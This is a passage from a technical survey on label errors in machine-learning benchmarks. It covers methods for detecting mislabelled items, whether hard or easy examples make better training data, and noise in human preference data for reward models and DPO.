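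*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) therefore used the method only to pick candidates for people to check. Chong and colleagues later repeated that check on 1,310 flagged reviews from the Stanford collection, with stricter controls against careless crowd workers. Most of the flagged labels were right. At least three of five workers confirmed the recorded label for 769 reviews and agreed on a different one for 183, while the other 358 had no majority.

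### Ranking by a pretrained model's loss

Chong and colleagues proposed a simpler method. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on a dataset's own labels and ranked examples it had not trained on by their loss. They also tried averaging the predictions of three such models. They had people check the top-ranked film reviews, taking as many as confident learning had flagged. In 69% of these reviews, the recorded label did not get a majority of the checkers' votes, compared with 41% of those flagged by confident learning.

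The comparison was uneven because confident learning had used a much weaker classifier, so they also applied it to the predictions of the three DeBERTa models. The scores below are the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the share of checked labels that are true errors, averaged as a reviewer works down the list. A random order would score about 0.05 in the first two rows and 0.20 in the third.

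| Data | Confident learning, weaker model | Loss of three DeBERTa models | The same models with confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, 5% human errors | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| NLI, 5% human errors | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Tweets, all the crowd's majority labels | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the better model. Across 13 pretrained models, those with lower loss on the task almost always detected errors more precisely. This is expected from the arithmetic about hard items, since fewer items are hard for a better model.

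The third row shows the limit of this procedure, as the models there had learned the crowd's habits from its labels. Correcting the top-ranked labels in the validation and test data lowered measured accuracy only from 89.3% to 88.5%, while true accuracy was 82.0%. With scattered human errors in 5% of the labels, the same procedure raised measured accuracy from 89.3% to 92.9%, close to the true figure of 93.0%.

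### Language models that never trained on the labels

A model can't learn a dataset's labelling errors if it doesn't train on that dataset. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used four language models without further training: GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral (7 billion weights) and Llama 3 (8 billion). Each model labelled every example with four differently worded prompts. The researchers averaged the probabilities for each possible label, took the label with the highest average as the ensemble's answer, and treated that average as its confidence.

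The task was to decide whether a generated text is factually consistent with a source. In one example, the source names Hillary Clinton as the 2016 Democratic nominee and the text reads "She is the nominee in 2016." The label in the dataset was "inconsistent", but the ensemble gave "consistent" a probability of 0.98. Two of the researchers judged every example where the ensemble contradicted the label, without seeing either answer, and discussed the ones they disagreed on. They judged the Clinton text to be consistent.

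They tested 160 examples from each of four datasets:

| Dataset | Texts judged | Ensemble contradicted the label | Label was wrong | Lower bound for the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue replies | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | Factual claims | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

The lower bounds are the bottom ends of 95% confidence intervals. In total, the ensemble contradicted about 182 of the 640 labels, and about 84 of those were wrong. A contradicted label was therefore still slightly more likely to be right than wrong. When the ensemble's confidence exceeded 95%, however, more than two thirds of the contradicted labels were wrong. The same trend appeared on SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries rated from 1 to 5, where Nahum and colleagues treated crowd ratings as the labels to be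 checked and expert ratings as correct. Larger ensembles also found errors more reliably.

In the training data, they automatically either deleted the examples whose labels the ensemble contradicted most confidently or reversed those labels. Both methods improved a fine-tuned DeBERTa, by up to 4%. Reversing worked better when the ensemble's confidence was high, probably because it kept all the texts. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen examples, or reversing their labels, brought no such gain.

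Correcting the test labels changed the measured scores much more. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, and PaLM 2's from 71% to 81%. The accuracy of a DeBERTa model trained on the original labels fell from 76% to 73%, presumably because it had learned some of the labelling errors and no longer got credit for repeating them.

The size of the language models' gain is less certain than its direction. The researchers checked only labels that the ensemble contradicted, and with two possible labels, every correction changed the label to the ensemble's answer, so corrections could only raise the ensemble's measured accuracy. If the ensemble made the same mistake as the original annotators, nobody checked the label, and the wrong answer still counted as correct. Chong and colleagues had warned that cleaning a benchmark with one model may favour models similar to it. GPT-4o, which was not in the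 ensemble for these datasets, gained about as much as GPT-4, but it comes from the same developer. The researchers could have estimated how many errors the method missed by having the experts also judge a random sample of the examples on which the ensemble and the label agreed.

### Items that abler models get wrong more often

A contradiction is stronger evidence if it comes mainly from the best models. On a hard item with a correct label, success should become more common as ability increases. On a mislabelled item it should become rarer, since the ablest models find the true answer and the key marks it wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this into a test, using a formula with four parameters for each item:

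P(match with the key) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

As before, θ is the model's ability, b the item's difficulty and a its discrimination. The floor c is the success rate of very weak models, and the ceiling d is the success rate of very able ones.

They fit the curve twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. With a ceiling of 1, the curve can rise or stay flat but cannot fall. With a ceiling of 0, it can fall or stay flat but cannot rise. The score is the difference in fit, measured by the average logarithm of the probability that each curve gives to the models' actual results:

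score = fit with d = 0 − fit with d = 1

Suppose ten weaker and ten stronger models answer a question with two options. Five of the weaker models match the key, but only one of the stronger ones does. The best curve with a ceiling of 1 is flat at the overall rate of 30%, which gives a fit of −0.61. A curve with a ceiling of 0 can fall from 50% to 10%, which gives a fit of −0.51. The score is the second fit minus the first, or 0.10, and a positive score flags the item. If nine of the stronger models had matched the key, the score would have been −0.10. If the item is so hard that every model guesses, both curves are flat and the score is about zero.

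Land and Bikel used 114 models from 2023 to 2026 and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. In the other four, the task is to pick the best of several responses, and developers use them to test reward models, which score responses during training. To avoid near-duplicates, they left out models whose results correlated at 0.8 or more with another model's. They first estimated each model's ability from items that models with higher overall accuracy were more likely to get right, then fitted the two curves to each item separately.

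The test flagged 874 items, or about 5%. Of the 200 with the highest scores, 95% were mislabelled. That figure excludes items marked as subjective in the reference labels, meaning that either answer is acceptable, so it does not measure how well the test separates wrong labels from disputed ones. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% were either mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items, or roughly 550. The test therefore found only a little over half of the mislabelled or subjective items.

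Much simpler methods came close. Ranking items by how often the ten most able models missed them gave a precision of 91.5% in the top 200, against 73.5% when all models counted equally. Most of the signal therefore comes from knowing which models to rely on. The full method also needs many models. Its precision in the top 100 fell from 98% with 114 models to 85% with 15 and 71% with seven.

Some of the errors were old, and nobody had rechecked them. In one school arithmetic problem, two people each eat four apples a day, and the question is how many they eat in 30 days. The answer key gives 150, which would be right if one of them ate only one apple a day. The correct answer is 240, which isn't among the options.

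One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the detected errors on the preference benchmarks, while the other reward models agreed with 38%. It had trained on 40 million pairs of responses from public preference data, so it may have seen the benchmark labels or closely related ones. Its developers may also have tuned it towards these benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because the training data are not public.

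### Shared mistakes and defensible answers

The reference labels behind the 95% came from GPT-5.4, which read other models' arguments for and against each key. Land and Bikel removed GPT-5.4 from the panel and got almost the same ranking, so its own answers had not produced the result. The result could still reflect a mistake that GPT-5.4 shares with the other strong models. Land and Bikel also read every item that scored above 0.05 themselves, except those in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-5.4 had caught many real errors, but it sometimes defended the key on items where either answer was acceptable.

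On GPQA Diamond, the test flagged six of 165 questions. Weaker models had answered these almost at random, while stronger ones had converged on a single answer that differed from the key. Land and Bikel count all six as false alarms because experts had written and validated the questions. If the experts are right, strong models can share a mistake that produces the same pattern of responses as a labelling error. But nobody rechecked the six keyed answers, so some of them may be wrong.

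More direct evidence comes from 27 items on which every generative model in the panel, over a hundred in all, contradicted the key. Land and Bikel inspected these items by hand and judged 22 to be mislabelled and five subjective. In three of the five, both responses solve a maths problem correctly, and the models all preferred the rejected one, which differs mainly in having neater mathematical typesetting.

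A shared preference of this kind also casts some doubt on the 22. Many come from the hardest part of RM-Bench, which pairs a short, correct response with a longer, formatted one containing a flaw, to check whether models choose style over substance. The test flagged 32% of the items in RM-Bench's hard chat section. Land and Bikel argue that the short responses are often too short to be useful, and some clearly are. One request for a program got a single sentence and no code. For other items, which response is better depends on how much a reader minds the flaw. The models' agreement can't settle those cases, because the models may share a preference for long answers, which is the bias the benchmark was built to detect.

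Strong models can also agree on one answer when a question has two fair readings. One problem says that a carriage costs $15 for the first paid hour and that "each hour after that is twice the cost". For three paid hours, the answer is $75 if the later hours cost $30 each and $105 if the price keeps doubling. The answer key gives $75, but all the leading reasoning models chose $105. Land and Bikel find the doubling more natural but class the item as subjective. The models' consensus shows which reading is more common, and changing the key to $105 would only replace one defensible answer with another.

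Sometimes the text alone doesn't determine the correct label. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding*, relabelled tweets after reading other posts by the same users. By this standard, 31.7% of 491 labels for the user's stance on issues such as abortion and 23.3% of 120 sentiment labels were wrong. The method assumes that people's views stay stable over the period the posts cover. It also changes the question from what a tweet expresses to what its author believes, so some of the original labels may have been right about the tweet. A panel of models that read only the tweet could all agree and still be wrong about its author.

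## Whether hard examples make better training data

Once a developer has dealt with the wrong labels in a dataset, the remaining examples still differ greatly in difficulty, and there may be money or computing time for only some of them. Many researchers would choose the hard ones, for these reasons:

1. Easy examples teach little. Once a model confidently predicts the gold label, the example hardly changes the weights.
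2. Hard examples lie near the boundary between the classes, so they show where it should run.
3. A developer with a limited budget should therefore spend it on the hardest examples.

But a large change to the weights does not always improve the model. Wrong labels that the model confidently contradicts cause the largest changes, and hard cases with unreliable labels can cause errors on easy items (hard case bias). The argument therefore depends on correct labels and on the model's ability to learn what the hard examples show.

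### Training on a third of the data

Swayamdipta and colleagues used their data maps to train RoBERTa on selected thirds of four datasets. These included the most ambiguous examples (highest variability) and the hardest to learn (lowest confidence). The table gives accuracy on out-of-distribution tests, whose items come from another source or aim to mislead models:

| Training data | Test | All | Random third | Most ambiguous third | Hard-to-learn third |
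|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (pronoun puzzles) | Winograd Schema Challenge | 86.0% | 85.6% | 87.6% | 87.2% |
| SNLI | NLI Diagnostics | 61.8% | 60.4% | 63.5% | 62.0% |
| MNLI | NLI Diagnostics | 65.0% | 64.6% | 66.9% | 65.3% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | Adversarial SQuAD | 81.7% | 78.3% | 83.9% | 83.3% |

The most ambiguous third beat the full dataset by about two points each time. On WinoGrande's own validation items, it scored slightly lower than the full dataset (78.7% against 79.7%) but higher than a random third (73.3%) or the third with the highest confidence (69.4%). The method saves no computing time, because drawing the map requires training on the full dataset first.

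Label quality may explain why training on the hard-to-learn third worked almost as well as training on the ambiguous third for WinoGrande but scored 1.5 points lower for SNLI. A simple detector flagged only 31 of WinoGrande's 40,000 training labels as suspicious, but about 15,000 of SNLI's 500,000.

### Why some easy examples are necessary

When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, or on an even smaller ambiguous subset, it did no better than chance, even after several restarts. It could still learn from random subsets of the same size. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous 17% with easy examples made training work, and accuracy on WinoGrande was then higher than with a random subset. Replacing too many examples lowered accuracy again.

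A likely reason is that hard examples are poor evidence of what the task is. A very positive review and a very negative one differ mainly in the reviewer's opinion. A mildly positive review and a mildly negative one differ only slightly in how favourable they are, but they also differ by chance in length, genre and the names they mention, so a model trained on few such pairs can't tell which difference matters.

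*Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) derives a similar result mathematically for a simple linear classifier. A developer should keep the hard examples when data are abundant and the easy ones when data are scarce. In *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, Ayed and Hayou (2023) report that random selection beats most of the methods they examine that choose examples by score, when a developer keeps 30% of the data or less.

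Curriculum learning presents easy examples first and hard ones later, which might help if a model needs them in that order. The evidence from pretraining is mixed. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) sorted 10 billion tokens of text from easy to hard by six measures and trained a model with half a billion weights on each version. With five of the measures, the model was ahead of one trained in random order for roughly the first 4 billion tokens, but the lead had shrunk or vanished by the end. The model trained on texts in order of perplexity got worse late in training, perhaps because the texts with the highest perplexity are often noisy as well as difficult.

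Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained for much longer, on 300 billion tokens, and sorted the text by word frequency, by the age at which people learn the words, or by the variety of verbs. Sorting made training steadier for models with up to about 160 million weights, but the differences were smaller at 410 million. Reversing the verb-variety order removed much of the gain in accuracy. Difficulty may not explain these results, because sorting also changed when the model saw each source. The frequency order, for example, put much of the computer code early in training.

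Human judgments of difficulty may work better than simple formulas for ordering training data. In *Beyond Shallow Heuristics* (2025), a very small BERT model learned better when trained on Simple Wikipedia before ordinary Wikipedia, and worse in the opposite order. A curriculum based on simple measures of difficulty was no better than random order.

### Examples a model can get right without learning the task

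Easy examples can also do harm if a model can answer them with a shortcut. The terminology task at WMT 2026, a machine translation competition, required systems to use the exact terms in a glossary. A translation model might turn "pull request" into "solicitud de extracción", although Spanish-speaking developers use the English term. If the glossary lists the term the model would have chosen anyway, the example can't teach the model to consult the glossary.

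Liao and Melero (2026), in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*, had an earlier version of their model translate each text without a glossary. They called an example hard if the output missed at least one required term. They then trained versions of the model on 76,000 terminology examples each, varying only the share that were hard. Accuracy on required terms rose from 78.7% when no examples were hard to 89.9% when all were. Making a quarter of the examples hard gave 71% of that gain. The gain was largest for translation into Russian, which did not appear in the terminology data, so the model had learned to follow glossaries rather than just memorising terms.

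A model trained on a random sample of the unfiltered examples scored within 1.3 points of the model trained only on hard ones, because the corpus already contained many hard sentences. Liao and Melero found the difference statistically significant, but their test accounts only for variation from the choice of test sentences. They trained one model per mixture, so part of such a small gap could be due to chance differences between training runs.

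NLI datasets contain a different shortcut. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) found that RoBERTa could label 72% of SNLI items correctly from the hypothesis alone. Their program, AFLite, trains many linear classifiers on random parts of the data, using RoBERTa's numerical representation of each example, and counts how often they predict each held-out label correctly. It then discards the most predictable examples and repeats the process on the rest.

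AFLite reduced SNLI from 550,000 examples to 182,000. Le Bras and colleagues trained a model on the reduced set and tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that models tend to get wrong if they rely on word overlap. For example, "The director praised the critic" does not follow from "The director was praised by the critic", although the words are nearly the same. On items of this kind, the model trained on the filtered third was right 94.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for a model trained on the full dataset and 56.6% for one trained on a random third.

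The filtered data also helped on Adversarial NLI, a dataset that people wrote to fool models. After further training on that dataset's own examples, the model first trained on the filtered third was 0.8 to 6.6 points more accurate than the one first trained on all of SNLI. Other tests were less favourable. On inferences that need general knowledge, the random third gave the best accuracy (56.4%, against 53.9% for the filtered third and 51.8% for the full set). Image models trained on a filtered 40% of the ImageNet photographs were 10.4% accurate on a set of deceptive images, compared with 8.5% for a random 40% and 20.6% for the full collection. Le Bras and colleagues point out that the image models, unlike RoBERTa, had no strong pretraining to build on. They may still have needed to learn from the easy images.

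AFLite can't distinguish an example that requires real understanding from one with a wrong or disputed label, since a linear classifier fails to predict the label of either. A stricter version of the filter lowered human accuracy on SNLI from 88.1% to 77.8%.

Another way to get hard examples is to have people write them adversarially, which means trying to fool a model. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions either adversarially or normally. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on varied questions from other sources. Doing well on a deliberately difficult test is therefore weak evidence that hard training data make a model better in general.

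### Hard examples a model can't learn from

In active learning, a model helps choose which items people should label next, often the ones it is least certain about. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight such methods with five models and four datasets of questions about pictures. The methods did little or no better than choosing items at random, and sometimes did worse.

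Data maps suggested why. Between 25% and 30% of the examples stayed at low confidence throughout training, and few of these had wrong labels. Karamcheti and colleagues inspected 100 low-confidence examples from each of two datasets, and all belonged to a few recognisable groups. Some questions required reading text in the picture, which those models could not do, or outside knowledge. Others were too vague, such as "What is on the shelf?" for a shelf with several objects. The active learning methods kept choosing these questions because the models remained uncertain about them.

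When Karamcheti and colleagues removed the worst half of the examples from the pool, active learning needed only a third to a half as many labels as random selection. Removing those examples required already having all the labels, so the experiment explains why active learning failed but doesn't offer a practical remedy. Which examples are outliers also depends partly on the model. Questions about text in pictures would be useful training data for a model that can read the text, but a question with several right answers is a poor example for any model.

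### Easy training data for hard tests

Hard examples are also expensive to label, and experts make more mistakes on them. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, asked how much a developer loses by using easy examples instead. They divided science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions by school level, number of reasoning steps and other measures, mostly human ones. Then they measured accuracy on the hard questions:

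share of gain recovered = (trained on easy − untrained) / (trained on hard − untrained)

The formula resembles the one for weak-to-strong generalisation, but uses the untrained model in place of the weak teacher. For Llama 2 70B, the share was usually between 70% and 100%.

Easy data could even be the better choice. On school and college science questions, training on easy examples gave higher accuracy on hard questions when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. When hard examples cost twice as much to label, spending the same money on easy ones also gave better results more often than not. Easy data helped less as the gap in difficulty grew. For college questions, the share recovered was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

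These results come from prompts with ten or fewer examples, or from training on at most a few hundred. Hase and colleagues suggest that such small sets bring out knowledge the model already has rather than teach it new skills. That would explain why the difficulty of the examples hardly mattered, but it also means the results can't show what tens of thousands of hard examples would add.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They used item response theory and the answers of more than 4,000 language models per dataset to rank the questions in six benchmarks by difficulty, then divided each into ten levels. They fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Fine-tuning helped most at neighbouring levels. When the training and test levels were far apart, in either direction,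 accuracy sometimes fell below that of the model before fine-tuning.

The two studies define difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures mostly had little or no correlation with difficulty for models, so a set of "hard" college questions may contain many that are easy for models. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 2 was less accurate on the human-rated hard questions too. Small datasets may also be a reason. A tenth of ARC, one of the benchmarks, is only 117 questions, and fine-tuning all of a model's weights on so few can damage abilities it already had. Questions that most models fail also tend to have more wrong answer keys, so models trained on the hardest level may have learned some wrong answers.

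### Right-or-wrong rewards

A common method for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times. It compares every attempt with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that two of eight attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the advantages are zero and the group teaches the model nothing. The chance of a useful group depends on the pass rate:

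| Pass rate | Chance that eight attempts include both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% |

The problems that are useful for training change as the model improves. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time will soon solve it every time and stop learning from it, while a problem it solves 10% of the time leaves much more room for improvement.

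Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, compared the hardest tenth of a training set with the easiest, middle and random tenths. They report gains of up to 47% from the hardest tenth, although the largest in their main tables is about 40 percentage points. On GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems, accuracy rose by this many points:

| Model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
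|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

For Qwen3-4B, 34% of the groups of answers to the hardest tenth of problems contained both right and wrong answers, compared with 4% for the easiest tenth. For Llama, which was weaker at the start, 21% of the groups from its easiest tenth were mixed, and the choice of problems mattered much less.

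On GSM8K, the hardest tenth beat a random tenth by only one to five points. The other evidence is weaker. On a second task, tracking shuffled objects, the lead was 4 to 15 points, but each tenth had only about a dozen problems. Pikus and colleagues also report that only the hardest tenth improved results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, but the test had 15 questions and the gain was one question.

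The hardest problems include those that the model never solves, which give no training signal, so developers often set both a minimum and a maximum difficulty. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) first discards problems that a weaker model solves too often, then keeps those that the model in training solves sometimes but not always. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes raising the minimum difficulty as the reasoning model improved. It warns that when a model solves nearly everything, small errors by the verifier can dominate the remaining signal. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) instead rewrites unsolved problems in easier forms and increases the difficulty gradually. Up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1 to 4% for earlier methods.

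All of these rules depend on pass rates, which are unreliable for hard problems. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, tested a model with half a billion weights on 1,023 mathematics problems and classed those with a pass rate of 10% or less as hard. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, the overlap between two independent selections (the number of problems in both divided by the number in either) was 0.63 to 0.73. They project that reaching 0.90 would take 242 attempts. An earlier procedure would have excluded 218 of the problems because the model earned no reward on them in at least one of five training runs, but the model solved 116 of these at least once in 128 later attempts per problem.

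An earlier paper called some problems unlearnable because models occasionally solved them but barely improved on them. Chakma and colleagues found that the model did improve on these problems, but at about a third of the rate for problems the earlier paper called learnable and a ninth of the rate for the easy ones. A model may therefore learn a hard problem slowly even when some of its attempts are correct.

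### What "hardest" means in each study

Differences in benchmarks and training methods may explain why Pikus and colleagues and Kordi and colleagues seem to contradict each other about the hardest tenth. GSM8K is easy for current models, so its hardest tenth contains many problems that a model can solve with a little training, while the hardest tenth of a difficult benchmark may contain hardly any. In reinforcement learning, a problem far beyond the model has no effect, because no attempt earns a reward. Fine-tuning pushes the model towards the reference answer even if the model has no way of working it out, which can encourage guessing or memorising.

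Yang and colleagues applied the idea of a middle range to fine-tuning. Their ZPD Detector estimates the probability that the model will answer each question correctly and selects the questions for which that probability is closest to one half. With a tenth of the data, this method beat random selection in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, but by only 0.1 to 2.4 points. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 41.6% without training, 89.8% after training on a random tenth, and 91.0% after training on the selected tenth. Much of the improvement from training on a random tenth may come from learning to give answers in the expected form, which almost any examples could teach.

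The large differences in these studies are mostly between hard examples and easy ones. A random sample contains both and usually came within a few points of the best selection. But it trailed a selected sample by more than five points on WinoGrande's own pronoun puzzles, on Adversarial SQuAD, on the items that exploit word overlap and, with two of three models, on the shuffled-objects task. A developer who suspects that a model relies on a shortcut has good reason to look for examples on which the shortcut fails. Otherwise, a random sample with some of the problems that models always solve removed is often hard to beat, and it is less likely to concentrate wrong labels.

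## Wrong labels in human preference data

In preference data, a wrong label marks the worse response as chosen and the better one as rejected. For many prompts, no answer key could show which response is better.

### From comparisons to rewards

The standard model of such choices, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each response a number for its quality, called its reward r. The probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

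P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

With rewards of 2 and 1, A wins 73% of the time.

A reward model is a language model trained to produce these numbers. Its loss on a pair is

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))]

which is cross-entropy applied to the Bradley-Terry probability. The difference between the two rewards is called the reward margin. A margin of 1 gives a loss of 0.31, and a margin of −1 gives 1.31. Developers then use reinforcement learning to steer the assistant towards responses with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

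Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. It uses the same loss but calculates the margin from the assistant's own probabilities before and after training:

margin = β ln [P_new(chosen) / P_old(chosen)] − β ln [P_new(rejected) / P_old(rejected)]

In DPO, the constant β determines how strongly training keeps the assistant close to its starting point. If β is 0.1 and training has made the chosen response 20 times as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the margin is 0.1 × ln 40 = 0.37. If the label is reversed, DPO directly trains the assistant to favour the worse response.

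### What counts as a wrong preference

Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators can disagree even when they all vote honestly. If two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, 27% of votes go to the one with the lower reward. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, therefore distinguish two kinds of noisy data. In "mislabelled" data, each preference flips with a fixed probability, as when an annotator clicks the wrong button, so the flipped labels are clearly errors. In "uncertain" data, annotators choose more randomly the closer the two rewards are, so a vote for the lower-reward response may not be an error.

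Asking annotators for their reasons helped separate errors from human label variation in NLI, but reasons may be less reliable for preference data. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 crowd workers each compared 20 pairs of responses. On four of the 20, the page that asked for a reason showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. The workers noticed only 9% of these 200 swaps. One worker had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other response, which describes Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate". In about a third of the trials, however, the reason still fitted the original choice, so some workers may have kept their preference without noticing the swap. The experiment shows that people can give a plausible reason for a label they never chose, but not that their original choices were wrong.

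### Estimates of disagreement and noise

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets for which they had every annotator's vote. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The researchers counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different responses, unless all the preferences were slight. They found divided preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

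They then looked for the causes in samples of pairs on which annotators disagreed, allowing several causes per pair. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In one pair, about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response had 356 words and the other 53. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, and prompts that left the task unclear contributed to 20% and 22%. More than 75% of the disagreements involved factors like these.

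Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, conclude from this study that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of the disagreements. The study did not measure annotation error directly. Its "errors" category covers false or broken responses, whose faults annotators may miss or weigh differently, rather than annotators' own mistakes. An annotator can also click the wrong button on a pair that differs in length, so disagreements over such pairs may include annotation errors. The 25% figure is therefore a rough interpretation of the causes of disagreement and should not be used as a noise rate.

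This disagreement has little effect on the scores that standard reward models give. Zhang and colleagues trained one such model on HelpSteer2's combined scores. The average difference between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.22 when they were divided. An assistant trained with such a model gets nearly as much reward for satisfying one side of a dispute as for giving a response that everyone prefers.

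Papers on noisy preferences often put the noise rate of public datasets at 20 to 40%. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used a program based on confident learning and obtained a much wider range:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Flagged as suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
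| UltraFeedback | Language models | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

Nobody checked the flagged labels, and most of the film-review labels that the same method flagged were right. For HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations from Anthropic, the program also apparently evaluated each response by itself, since it processed 321,600 items, exactly twice the number of training pairs. This makes the HH-RLHF figure less reliable, because a rejected response can be good and a chosen one bad, as in the pair about ketchup and smoothies. A program that doesn't compare the two responses can flag such labels even when they are correct.

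Error rates can also be estimated from how often people agree. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the HH-RLHF annotators on about 63% of pairs. This implies that each group was wrong about 25% of the time if both were equally reliable and made independent mistakes, or that the annotators were wrong 37% of the time if the researchers were always right. Wu infers an error rate of only 10 to 15% from the same agreement. All of these figures assume that each pair has a right order, which the study of divided pairs makes doubtful.

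### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect reward models by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a randomly selected share of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. At each swap rate, Wu trained DeBERTa (86 million weights) five times and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion weights) three times. Wu then measured pairwise accuracy, the share of 8,552 unaltered test pairs in which the model gave the chosen response the higher reward.

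| Labels swapped | Fall in DeBERTa's accuracy | Correlation between reward and length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 0.15 |

DeBERTa's accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% of the labels swapped and fell to chance only at 50%. The average reward margin shrank much sooner. According to curves fitted to the results, it halved at a swap rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

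The Bradley-Terry model predicts some of this. Suppose 90% of error-free votes favour one response, which corresponds to a reward margin of 2.20. With 16% of labels swapped, the recorded share is 0.16 + 0.68 × 0.90 = 77%, and the margin falls to 1.22. The same response still ranks higher, so accuracy doesn't change. Halving every reward would also leave all rankings the same, so a smaller margin doesn't by itself mean worse choices. But halving the rewards would weaken them relative to the penalty in reinforcement learning.

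Other results show that the choices did get worse. With 10% swaps, DeBERTa ordered 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, and with 30% swaps, 20%, although some pairs would change between any two training runs. The models also relied more on length. With 50% swaps, the model had learned nothing about quality but still tended to rank longer responses higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between reward and length. The correlation in the table falls at 50% because all the rewards are close to zero, whereas rank correlation ignores the size of the differences.

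Wu then had each DeBERTa or Gemma reward model choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. A model trained on the original labels judged the choices. Choosing with a model trained on unswapped labels raised the judge's score by 0.335, while choosing with one trained on 50% swapped labels gave no improvement over a random response. Yet every reward model's own scores for its choices rose as it had more responses to choose from, because the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of any eight among them. The judge's scores favour reward models that resemble it, so an independent judge would have been a better test.

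Accuracy alone is therefore a poor check on a reward model. The test labels are noisy too, which hides part of any decline. If a quarter of them are wrong at random, a measured fall of 4.5 points corresponds to a true fall of 9. Accuracy also counts a narrow win the same as a wide one and doesn't show whether a model is choosing responses by their length. Developers can test for that with pairs in which the better response is shorter, and they can have people judge the responses that the reward model selects. In Wu's experiment, statistical comparisons of several training runs detected swapped labels even when only 10% were swapped, but these comparisons require a reference model known to be trained on clean labels, which developers seldom have.

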